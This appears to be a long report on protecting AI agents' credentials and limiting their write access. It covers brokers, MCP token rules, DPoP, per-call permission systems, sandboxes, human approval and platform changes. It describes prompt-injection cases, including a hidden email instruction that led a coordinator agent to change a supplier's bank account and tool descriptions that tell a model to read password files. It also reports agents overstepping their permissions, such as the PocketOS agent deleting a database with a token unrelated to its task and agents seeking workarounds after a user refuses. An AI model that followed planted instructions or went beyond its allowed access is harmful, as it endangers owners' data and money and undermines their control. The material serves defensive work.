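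SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review old approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Because keys did not appear in the log, developers would have to look for unexplained charges or connections to unfamiliar servers. Anyone who ran a third-party kit they didn't fully trust during those 11 weeks should probably replace their keys anyway.

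A broker needs to treat the key, its destination and the owner's approval as one record, so if the destination changes, the old approval should no longer count. Similarly, Comet's Opik now asks for the key again when a user changes the provider's address. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol added a related requirement that an agent application store its login credentials with the name of the authorization server that issued them and not use them with any other.

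A stricter broker could tie each approval to the exact version of a kit. That would catch other malicious changes too, but the developer would have to approve every update and might soon stop reading the prompts.

Brokers also depend on the barrier between the agent and the host. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) covers an earlier flaw that let code in a sandbox reach files elsewhere on a Mac. If one of those files contained a key, the agent could read it without going through the broker. Docker normally stores keys in the operating system's password store, but uses an ordinary file on Linux machines without one.

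### Tokens that expire

A short lifetime limits the damage from a leaked OAuth token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them. It does require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop apps. Each time the app uses its refresh token, it gets a new one and the old one stops working. If a thief and the app both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, which can reveal the theft.

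MCP also limits where a token works. The agent application must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A token stolen from a calendar server should be useless at the mail server. The mail server must also get a separate token for the mail provider rather than pass on the agent's.

A token can start with few permissions and gain more later. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), if the mail assistant has permission only to read files and tries to change one, the server can reject the request and specify the missing scope. The application can then ask the owner to approve it. This is better than requesting every scope at the start, but the application should include all its earlier scopes in the new request so that it doesn't lose them. A long-running agent may therefore accumulate permissions it needed only once.

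MCP's rules have changed with every version, as Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, shows:

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No standard method |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Tokens for a named server |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | A check that the response came from the expected authorization server |

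Older servers may still follow earlier rules or have no authorization at all. Skverer's 2025 survey is too old to show how many now follow the current rules.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension that lets an employer decide centrally which servers its staff can use. Employees sign in once instead of approving each server separately. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are among the extension's early adopters.

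Agents that run unattended are harder to fit into this system. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) that MCP authorization assumes somebody will approve access in a browser. An agent that starts at 3 a.m. on a cloud server has nobody to do that. They plan to give such agents their own standard identity so that owners don't have to paste in long-lived keys.

### Tokens that a thief can't use

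A thief can still use a stolen token until it expires. *RFC 9449* defines a way to prevent this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). It uses a private key to make digital signatures and a linked public key that anyone can use to check them.

1. The agent application creates the pair and keeps the private key.
2. It signs its request for an access token, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key.
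3. For each later request, the application signs a new proof that includes the address and the time.
4. The service checks the proof and rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't make the signature, so the token is useless to them. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky already requires DPoP for every authorized request, and a security standard for open banking accepts it. For MCP, Soria Parra and Delimarsky still listed finalizing DPoP as future work in August 2026.

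DPoP protects a token only while the private key stays secret. If the key is in a file beside the token, malware can take both. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but malicious code on the same machine may still be able to use the chip to create signatures. DPoP also doesn't protect ordinary API keys, and agents can use it only with services that support it.

### The Agent Authenticator

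In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a design called the Agent Authenticator that combines several of these ideas. It builds on passkeys, which let people sign in to websites without a password. A passkey's private key stays on the person's device, and the browser lets it work only on the website it belongs to. But a person has to confirm each login, usually with a fingerprint or a PIN, which an agent working alone can't do.

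The Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that holds the agent's private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. It would work like this:

1. The owner reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey. This signed "mandate" lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
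2. When the agent wants to use a service, the software that runs the agent tells the authenticator which service it is connected to. The model can't supply a false address.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. For a risky action, such as publishing a software package, it also sends the details to the owner's phone for approval.
4. The authenticator signs the request, and the service checks the signature and the mandate.
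5. The service issues a short-lived token, which works only with the agent's key.

An agent could delegate part of its task to another agent only if its mandate allowed delegation. The second agent would get no permissions that the first one lacked. The authenticator would also record every request it signed or refused.

Ganesan has not fully built the design and reports no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. He estimates that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. He counts the Nx attack as blocked because the developers' machines would have had no credentials on disk to steal. That would be true only if every service those developers used had adopted the design and the developers had moved their own credentials off the disk as well as their agents'.

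Ganesan acknowledges other weaknesses in the design. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious code may be able to imitate the agent. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Owners may also approve requests on their phones without reading them, as many people already do with coding agents.

### What a stolen key could cost

The theft from METR shows how much an expiry time or spending cap might save. The thief used about $600,000 in model credits over three weeks, an average of about $1,190 an hour, or $28,600 a day.

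| Credential | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Key valid for three weeks | The thief uses it the whole time | $600,000 |
| One-hour token | Stolen just after the service issued it | $1,190 |
| One-hour token | Stolen halfway through the hour | $595 |
| One-hour token | The thief can get new tokens for five days | $143,000 |
| Key with a cap of $1,000 a day | Nobody notices for three weeks | $21,000 |
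| Key with a cap of $20,000 a day | Nobody notices for three weeks | $420,000 |

These figures assume that the thief spends at the average rate, up to any cap, and that the provider enforces the expiry times and caps exactly. The first assumption probably understates the loss from the one-hour token, because a thief who knows it will soon expire could run many requests at once. At ten times the average rate, the thief would spend $11,900 before the token expired.

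The second and third rows also assume that the thief can't renew the token. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that refresh tokens are particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user has left. A thief who stole a refresh token could also use it to renew access. At METR, the thief could also have returned for a new token while the server was still exposed. The five days in the table are illustrative, since METR said only that the server was exposed for "several days".

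A daily spending cap works even if the thief can renew the token, but it has to leave room for the owner's normal use. An individual might manage with $1,000 a day, while an organization that runs large tests might need $20,000 or more. If the owner and the thief share a cap, the owner's requests will start to fail once they reach it, which would probably lead the owner to discover the theft well before three weeks had passed. METR couldn't set a cap on its key, so this protection also depends on the provider.

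The calculation covers only the cost of running models. A thief with a one-hour token for a database might copy or delete everything in it within minutes.

### Misusing a key without seeing it

Using a broker to keep a key secret from an agent doesn't prevent someone from tricking the agent into misusing it. If a malicious email persuades the mail assistant to send the budget to a stranger, the request still goes to the approved mail provider, and the broker adds the key as usual.

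The deletion at PocketOS is a harder case. Dodds writes that with Kody, the agent would not have found a raw token in a file. That might have prevented the deletion, since the agent used a token unrelated to its task. But if the owner had connected the same token to the broker so that the agent could manage web domains, Railway would have been an approved destination. A broker that checked only the destination would then have let the deletion request through. Dodds acknowledges that the token's excessive permissions were a separate problem.

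A broker would have done more against the thief at METR, because the agent would have had no key to reveal. The thief could not have taken one and used it for three weeks. But while the server was open, the thief could still have asked the agent to run models, and the broker would have charged those requests to METR.

The Corvic researchers came to a similar conclusion when they rated eight threats with and without their vault, on a scale from 1 to 25:

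| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| The user pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The key goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The researchers based these five ratings on their own judgement, not on measured attack rates. But they rate their own company's product as little help against excessive permissions, which is some reason to trust their judgement.

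Short-lived tokens and DPoP don't solve this problem either. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token valid for an hour would not have prevented it. With DPoP, the agent application would have signed the deletion request like any other. The Agent Authenticator could have rejected the request, but only if the owner's mandate had excluded deletions or required approval for them.

### Replacing and cancelling keys

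Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, and revocation means cancelling a key so the service no longer accepts it. For routine rotation, an owner can create the new key, update every program that uses the old one, and then cancel the old key. If the key has leaked, the owner should usually cancel it first and accept that some programs will stop working for a while.

A broker makes it easier to replace a key because the programs behind it don't have their own copies. The owner has to change the key in only one place, so cancelling the old one is less likely to break something.

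A new key may not take effect immediately. In Docker Sandboxes, if a developer changes a key that all sandboxes share, running sandboxes don't pick up the new value until the developer recreates them. When Docker gets a key from an outside password vault, it keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default. Some agents may fail if the developer cancels the old key before they get the new one, but a stolen copy of the old key keeps working until the developer cancels it.

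A cancelled OAuth token may also keep working for a while. Some services check with the authorization server whenever they receive a token, so they can reject a cancelled one immediately. Others check only the signature and expiry date in the token and may accept it until it expires. A short lifetime limits how long a cancelled token keeps working. The owner also needs to cancel the refresh token.

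The owner should also find out how the key leaked, because an agent that reveals its key to anyone who asks will reveal the new one too. The thief may have created other ways in, like the login key at METR, that still work after the owner cancels the stolen key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends keeping a list of every connection, with its owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement method. It also recommends testing revocation before an emergency. A test might reveal that nobody knows which programs use a key, or that the only person who can cancel it has left the company.

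Deleting a file that contains a leaked key doesn't cancel the key. As Dodds points out, a key given to an agent for one task can end up in synced transcripts, a vendor's logs and settings copied to a new computer. The owner may not know about all of these copies or be able to delete them. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that was still active months after staff had deleted the file containing it.

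## Can write access be limited while agents stay useful?

A credential broker hides a key from the agent, but the agent can still misuse the access the key grants. The direct remedy is to grant less access, and the simplest ways to do that predate agents. An owner can give each agent its own account, make the account read-only unless the task involves changes, and connect only the tools the task needs.

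Suppose an agent writes a weekly sales report. Its owner can create a database account for it that can only read the sales tables. This adds almost no overhead when the agent runs, because databases check permissions anyway.

Leaving out tools can also break up dangerous combinations. Errico and colleagues suggest choosing tools so that an agent is less likely to have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Someone without a technical background may not notice when a new server adds the last missing part.

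### Why owners skip the simple remedies

Many MCP servers accept a database connection that the owner already set up for something else, so reusing an existing account is the quickest way to start. Ma and colleagues point out that a separate account requires coordinating identities and rules across the server, the deployment and the database. In a company, that may involve three different people.

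An account shared by several servers is hard to restrict. If a reporting server only reads data and a maintenance server creates tables, the account has to allow both. Some services also don't offer a suitable permission. Gmail, for example, has none that limits recipients.

An agent's work also changes over time. An owner who asks the reporting agent to correct one wrong figure will get an error, and may then grant write access and never revoke it.

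### A ceiling for each database server

Ma and colleagues found excess authority in 81.5% of the database servers they studied. They designed a check called MAP for servers that share an account. An administrator gives each server process a maximum access level, which from lowest to highest can be read-only, write or admin. MAP allows a database command only if its class is at or below that level.

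| Sample command | Class | Read-only ceiling | Write ceiling | Admin ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT total FROM sales` | Read-only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `DELETE FROM sales` | Write | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| `DROP TABLE sales` | Admin | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

The last two commands both destroy the sales figures. The first removes every row and leaves an empty table, while the second removes the table too. A write ceiling therefore gives little protection against losing data.

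MAP applies the rule in the kernel, the core of the operating system:

1. When a process tries to send data, MAP looks up its ceiling. Processes that the administrator hasn't listed are unaffected.
2. MAP checks whether the data is a query to a known database and finds the first keyword.
3. It uses the keyword to determine the command's class. An unfamiliar keyword counts as admin.
4. If the class is above the ceiling, the send fails and the database never receives the command.

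Two servers can thus share an account and have different limits, even if it is an administrator's account.

In 2,000 test queries to MySQL and PostgreSQL databases, MAP classified every command correctly. Ma and colleagues then ran it with 123 real MCP servers, giving each the lowest ceiling that covered the commands in its code. All the legitimate operations they tried worked. On 31 servers with passwords written into their code, they set a read-only ceiling and tried to change data and delete a table. MAP blocked every attempt.

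The check added 28 microseconds, or 4.4%, to the average query, but query time at the 99th percentile rose by 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 queries a second to 1,225. The average delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model, but the lost throughput might matter for a busy database.

MAP has several limits:

- Its design assumes that the server runs on the same machine as the database, which excludes many hosted databases.
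- It doesn't choose among tables, so a read-only server can still read the payroll if its account can.
- Its classes are broad. A server that only reads and adds rows needs a write ceiling, which also lets it change and delete existing rows.
- It checks only the first keyword. A PostgreSQL message can contain several commands, and a command that begins with `SELECT` can call a stored function that changes data. Either might get past a read-only ceiling, and Ma and colleagues don't report testing them.
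- It lets through database messages in formats it doesn't support.

A dedicated account with narrow permissions avoids most of these problems, so MAP makes more sense as a second barrier or for accounts that can't be separated.

### Permissions for a single task

A ceiling stays the same from one task to the next, but an agent may summarize payments in the morning and make one in the afternoon. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, propose deciding on each tool call separately. Under their sample policy for a bank, a payment works like this:

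1. The model requests the payment and states its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A program outside the model checks that the policy allows payments for that purpose and that the agent has permission to look up the balance, which the policy requires first.
3. The program checks where the recipient's account number came from. If it appears only in untrusted text, such as a stranger's note on a transaction, the program refuses.
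4. If everything passes, the program issues a token for one payment within 30 seconds.

The third step is the hardest to get right. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the recipient may appear only in the file. A policy that accepts recipients from the file lets whoever wrote it choose who gets paid, but rejecting them stops the agent from paying the bill.

On the benchmark AgentDojo, which plants attacks in the data that agents read, AGENTCAP cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. When there were no attacks, it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, some of them through details that the policy did not protect.

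Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's tasks, whereas an agent's owner doesn't know what they will ask it to do next month. The two researchers also leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

AGENTCAP can also penalize honest mistakes heavily. It lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal, and with the default settings, one refusal cuts a score of 0.8 to 0.56. The agent would then need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8, the score the sample policy requires for payments.

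*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested a simpler limit, letting the agent call only the functions its task needed. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, but with only 37 tasks, that drop could be due to chance. Alhindi took the list of functions from the benchmark's own solutions, so these results are a best case.

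All the attacks that still worked used functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent was allowed to send money so that it could pay the user's bill, and it used that permission to pay the attacker.

Limits like these restrict what a misled model can do, but they don't make it harder to mislead. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) submitted the same model requests with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task. Across five small models, harmful requests went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad token and never with the limited ones. The zero is close to true by definition, because the study counted a request as harmful only if it was outside the task's permissions. But the models still made 2,054 such requests, and the limited tokens didn't block any request that the task allowed.

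Developers can also train a model to use less of its access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) reduced a small model's unnecessary use of authority by about 7 percentage points. They recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes. Relying on the model alone would be risky. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on four models succeeded an average of 91% of the time with one agent design and 79% with another.

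### Keeping untrusted text away from private data and actions

Meta's "Rule of Two", as Alhindi explains it, allows an agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to change things or send data out. The rule is slightly broader than Willison's trifecta because it also covers agents that can delete data but not send it anywhere.

The mail assistant has all three properties. Its owner could limit it to mail from colleagues or disconnect the private files, but either change would make it less useful.

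Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily solve this. Alhindi built a team of agents to handle a small firm's bills. One agent read suppliers' emails, others checked invoices or made payments, and a coordinator managed the list of suppliers' bank accounts. Each agent followed the Rule of Two, but because they passed text to one another, the team as a whole had all three properties.

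Alhindi then sent an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

The remedy was to replace the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached an agent. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it wouldn't help an agent that summarizes customers' complaints.

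CaMeL is a more general design that uses two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other has no tools and extracts information from untrusted text. An ordinary interpreter runs the plan and records where each piece of information came from and who may see it.

If the owner says "send Dana the budget she asked for", a malicious email can't add a step that sends the budget to someone else. The email might still supply a false value, so CaMeL tracks where each value came from. But if the owner says "deal with my inbox", the planning model has little information to plan with.

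### Task completion beside attack success

An agent that refuses to do anything is safe from prompt injection. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore argues for reporting attack success and task completion together.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide the broadest comparison. (This is a different team from MAP's.) Their software rewrites an attack over six rounds according to what has worked so far. Besides CaMeL, they tested three other systems that limit what an agent can do:

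- Progent restricts tool calls to rules that a model derives from the user's request.
- DRIFT holds the agent to a plan and uses a model to look for conflicting instructions.
- ROPE accepts sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, only if they trace back to the user.

The table shows each result without and then with the limit. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

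| Limit | Study and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 81% → 78% | 46% → 5% |
| Only the task's functions | Alhindi, GPT-4o-mini | 68% → 58% | 48% → 7% |
| Tokens limited to the task | Hagverdiyev, six AgentDojo tasks | 9 → 9 of 24 runs | 11 → 0 of 24 runs |
| Progent | *AutoDojo*, GPT-5.4-mini | 77% → 74% | 9% → 2% |
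| DRIFT | Same | 77% → 51% | 9% → 1% |
| CaMeL | Same | 77% → 53% | 9% → 2% |
| ROPE | Same | 77% → 67% | 9% → 2% |
| Progent, open-ended tasks | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | 47% → 7% | 59% → 13% |
| DRIFT, open-ended tasks | Same | 47% → 18% | 59% → 8% |
| ROPE, open-ended tasks | Same | 47% → 43% | 59% → 3% |

Limits on agents can stop most attacks, but how much they reduce agents' usefulness depends heavily on how open-ended the work is. Progent lost 3 points on the ordinary tasks and 40 on the open-ended ones, which fits the large losses Nguyen and colleagues measured when they adapted it for shell commands. ROPE is a promising exception, but some of its developers also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be valuable.

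Open-ended requests are also easier to attack. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79% of cases when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in a document, and in 32% when the request specified everything. The first group had only 24 cases, but the pattern is plausible because the agent has to take instructions from the document to complete an open-ended request.

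Filters that look for malicious text can leave an agent more useful than CaMeL does. In a smaller test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90%. An owner might accept the filter for an agent that books restaurants and prefer CaMeL for one that makes payments.

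However, filters may do worse once attackers adapt. A filter called PIGuard blocked all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% succeeded after *AutoDojo* rewrote them.

### Asking a person

Many platforms ask the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

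In a test with dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a vendor whose blog relays Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% but still missed 116.

Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used the results to support making this classifier the default on most plans in August 2026. The rate of false alarms also matters, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%.

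Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts, though they may also reject a plan because they want something different. Approving a plan also replaces many decisions with one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce prompts, which is to ask only when an action would cross a sandbox boundary.

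Many approval prompts also don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a setup script without showing which files the script will delete.

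*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests prompts that tie approval to an action's exact effects. Agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't account for people getting tired of the prompts.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal, which is a problem if the user objected to the goal and not just the command.

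Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub's Copilot agent became 9.1 percentage points more likely to approve it. The code may have improved, but the same reviewers also became more lenient with some other agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more. Watching and interrupting may work well for a long coding task, but wouldn't have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

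### What sandboxes leave open

A sandbox limits which files an agent can open and which internet addresses it can contact. If a coding agent could open only its project folder, it couldn't find a token stored elsewhere or damage the owner's photos. The scanner by Huang and colleagues recommends giving an MCP server only the folders it needs, preferably read-only.

For an agent to use its credential for an outside service, the sandbox has to let it contact that service. The sandbox usually can't distinguish a request that emails a harmless reply from one that emails the owner's tax return. Even if the sandbox protects the laptop, the agent can still delete a database at a hosting company if its credential allows it.

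*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly notes that a sandbox controls whether an agent can get information, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. Tracking the information could fill this gap, but that is difficult because a language model mixes everything it reads.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

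The sandbox's own code may also have flaws. Alhindi's system uses seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. It is small enough that researchers have proved mathematically that certain versions enforce their access rules, but the prototype ran on a version the proofs don't cover. When a script took complete control of the agent, the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks, and the rest used functions the agent was allowed to call.

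### Making mistakes reversible

If an agent needs permission to change data, its owner can still make the changes possible to undo.

**Backups** need to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them, such as under a separate account whose credentials it never receives. Restoring a backup still doesn't recover changes made after it was created. If a company backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the company loses 16 hours of work.

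**Staged changes** don't take effect until someone approves them. A coding agent can open a pull request, and a mail assistant can save a draft. The reviewer sees the combined result, which is probably easier to judge than a series of commands, but the work has to wait for the reviewer.

**Delayed deletion** hides data for a while before removing it, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The agent must not be able to skip the delay. One Gmail scope fits this approach because it lets an agent read mail, send it and move it to the trash, but not permanently delete it.

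None of these helps once the agent has emailed a secret to a stranger, and a payment may be hard to recover. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. A platform could go further and let agents take reversible actions without asking, so that people see fewer prompts and can focus on the ones that matter.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Measured cost |
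|---|---|---|---|
| Separate read-only account | Changes to the data | Copying data that the account can read | No figure; setup takes work |
| Only the functions the task needs | Use of any other function | Misuse of the permitted functions | Tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, possibly by chance |
| MAP | Database commands above the server's ceiling | The wrong table, or harmful commands within the ceiling | 28 microseconds per query on average; 13.6% of median throughput |
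| Permissions for each call (AGENTCAP) | Actions and recipients that the policy doesn't allow | Details that the policy fails to protect | 3.1 to 7.2 points fewer AgentDojo tasks |
| Separate planning and reading (CaMeL) | Planted instructions that would add steps | False information that the plan is allowed to use | 25 to 51 points fewer tasks across five models |
| Human approval | Dangerous actions that the person recognizes | 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test | 0.75 prompts per task with simulated approvers |
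| Sandbox | Access to other files and addresses | Misuse of a service that the agent may contact | No figure; each new capability needs configuring |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, sent messages, and damage that nobody notices in time | No figure; storage and delays |

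## What have platforms, marketplaces and public bodies done about it?

An owner can give an agent a read-only account, but the companies that run databases, marketplaces and other services decide what strangers can do with a new database table by default, what a marketplace lists and whether to cancel a leaked key. Some of these companies have changed their policies since early 2026.

### Safer defaults for new tables

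Supabase, which hosted Moltbook's database, made the most direct change. Under its old default settings, every new table gave anonymous visitors permission to read, add, change and delete rows, and only row-level security (RLS) could stop them. According to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), web pages can't reach a new table under the new default until the developer grants access. Supabase planned the change in three steps:

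- From 28 April 2026, developers could choose the new behaviour when they created a project.
- From 30 May, it started to become the default for new projects.
- On 30 October, Supabase would extend it to all existing projects.

A build record at Coveralls (2026), a code-testing service, shows Supabase making the same change in its local development tool on 10 June.

Supabase explains that a person used to review each database change and turn on RLS along the way, but agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody checks. The new default also makes mistakes visible, because a developer who forgets to grant access gets an error. Under the old default, the app still worked when a developer forgot to turn on RLS.

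The change applies only to new tables. Existing tables keep their permissions, so the change would not have closed Moltbook's tables. Granting access doesn't turn on RLS, so a developer who grants both read and write access without adding rules recreates the original flaw. Supabase's error message includes the command that grants the missing permission, so that a coding agent can fix the problem itself. An agent told to get the app working may run that command without considering whether the table should be public.

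Before Moltbook launched, Supabase already put warning labels on tables without RLS, emailed alerts to project owners and ran automatic scans for common mistakes, according to a review it published three weeks earlier (Supabase, 2026). It also turned on RLS for tables created in its dashboard, but developers who used other tools had to set this up themselves. Moltbook's tables were open despite these measures. The site was only days old, so an alert might have arrived too late or gone unread, but the case suggests that safe defaults protect better than warnings.

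Supabase's *Changelog* (2026) lists several smaller changes. Since April, someone with only a public key can no longer download a description of a project's tables, and projects created since 29 June also hide this information in a second query interface. Hiding it would have slowed Wiz at Moltbook, though Wiz also learned table names from error messages. A testing tool, in preview since April, shows developers which rules apply to each type of user. It runs only queries that read data, so it would not have revealed that strangers could edit posts.

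Since July, Supabase no longer logs each database connection for new projects and existing ones on the Free and Pro plans unless the owner turns this on. Supabase wanted to reduce clutter, but those logs could help an owner find out whether someone had used a leaked database password.

The AI app builder Replit now separates development data from live data, which protects customers who never change a setting. Prisma (2026), which makes database management tools, extended its "AI safety checkpoint" in July to cover a command that can lose data. It also fixed a problem that had stopped its newer tool from importing the RLS rules it generated for Supabase. Developers can't easily follow a host's safer rules if their other tools don't support them.

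### What a marketplace listing proves

In late 2025, a publisher could list a server in the official MCP registry by proving control of a GitHub repository or a web domain. Errico and colleagues point out that the registry required no code review, security audit or malware scan, and they worry that users will take a listing as a sign of safety. Package names can cause similar confusion. When they wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but the Python registry PyPI had two unofficial packages with official-looking names.

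A publisher check can show who controls a listing, but an unknown publisher with a real domain can still upload malware. If the publisher signs a package, others can check that nobody has altered it since. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, that the protocol doesn't require servers to prove their identity with a signature. They recommend signing tool descriptions and identifying packages by their contents, so that a changed package can't pass for the one a reviewer approved.

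This would help against a server that becomes malicious after people have come to trust it. It would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version.

Marketplaces can also remove a bad listing after someone reports it, as SkillsMP did with 83 malicious skills. Removal protects future users, but people who already installed the skill may still have a copy, and the attacker may still have those users' keys.

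### Harmful instructions without harmful code

Scanning a skill's code can miss harm that comes from its written instructions. Suppose a skill for the mail assistant contains a script that adds up invoices, but its instructions tell the agent to email each customer's file to an outside address for "verification". A code scanner would find only the arithmetic, and the agent would send the files with its own mail tool, which the marketplace never examined.

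MCP servers have the same problem because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. According to Shen and colleagues, the descriptions are free text that the protocol doesn't validate and that is invisible to most monitoring systems. A calculator's description could contain an instruction for the model to read a password file first and include its contents in the calculation. Users have reported manipulated descriptions on two MCP marketplaces, Smithery and Glama.

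Errico and colleagues add that a reviewer can tell from an ordinary program's code what it may do, but can't list in advance every sequence of steps an agent might choose.

A marketplace could also have a language model read the instructions. That should catch crude attacks, but harmful and legitimate instructions can look almost the same. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. An email server is supposed to send email, so a reviewer would have to notice the extra recipient and know it didn't belong there. An attacker may also write the instructions to mislead the reviewing model.

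### What key issuers can do

A company that issues keys can cancel a leaked one without waiting for its owner. Supabase does this for secret keys in its newer format:

1. GitHub's scanning service finds a Supabase secret key in public code.
2. Supabase cancels the key immediately.
3. Supabase notifies the project's owner and explains how to replace it.

Automatically cancelling a leaked key can take down a working app. A temporary outage is usually the smaller risk if the key bypasses row-level security, but cancelling a key that only gives access to weather forecasts might do more harm than the leak.

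Many issuers probably don't cancel leaked keys automatically, since most of the old secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked. Even automatic cancellation may be too slow to stop a thief like the one hrbrmstr recorded, who tried stolen credentials within seconds. In January, Supabase was working with GitHub to block code containing a secret key before it reached the repository. Neither cancellation nor blocking covers keys that leak outside a repository, such as the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages.

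Issuers can also offer narrower and shorter-lived keys. Since 6 October, all Supabase customers have been able to limit a personal access token to particular projects and permissions, including when an agent uses it through Supabase's MCP server. A preview feature from May lets a project's owner grant database access for up to 90 days. That is safer than a permanent password, but it can still leave a thief plenty of time to use stolen access.

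Issuers also decide whether customers can set a spending limit on a key. METR couldn't set one on its key that was stolen. An issuer has less reason to offer strict limits if it can charge customers for whatever a thief uses.

### Official and community guidance

Public bodies and industry groups have mostly published advice. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, released a top-ten list for AI agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

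In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to approach the problem. NIST then published *Back to the Future*, which gives advice drawn partly from the replies. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers.

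| Date | Source | On keys | On write access and other permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OWASP | Names identity and privilege abuse as a major risk | Names tool misuse as a major risk |
| February 2026 | Booth and colleagues | Ask how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys | Ask how to set least privilege for unpredictable agents |
| April 2026 | Coalition for Secure AI | A short-lived, unique identity for each agent | A fresh identity check before every critical operation |
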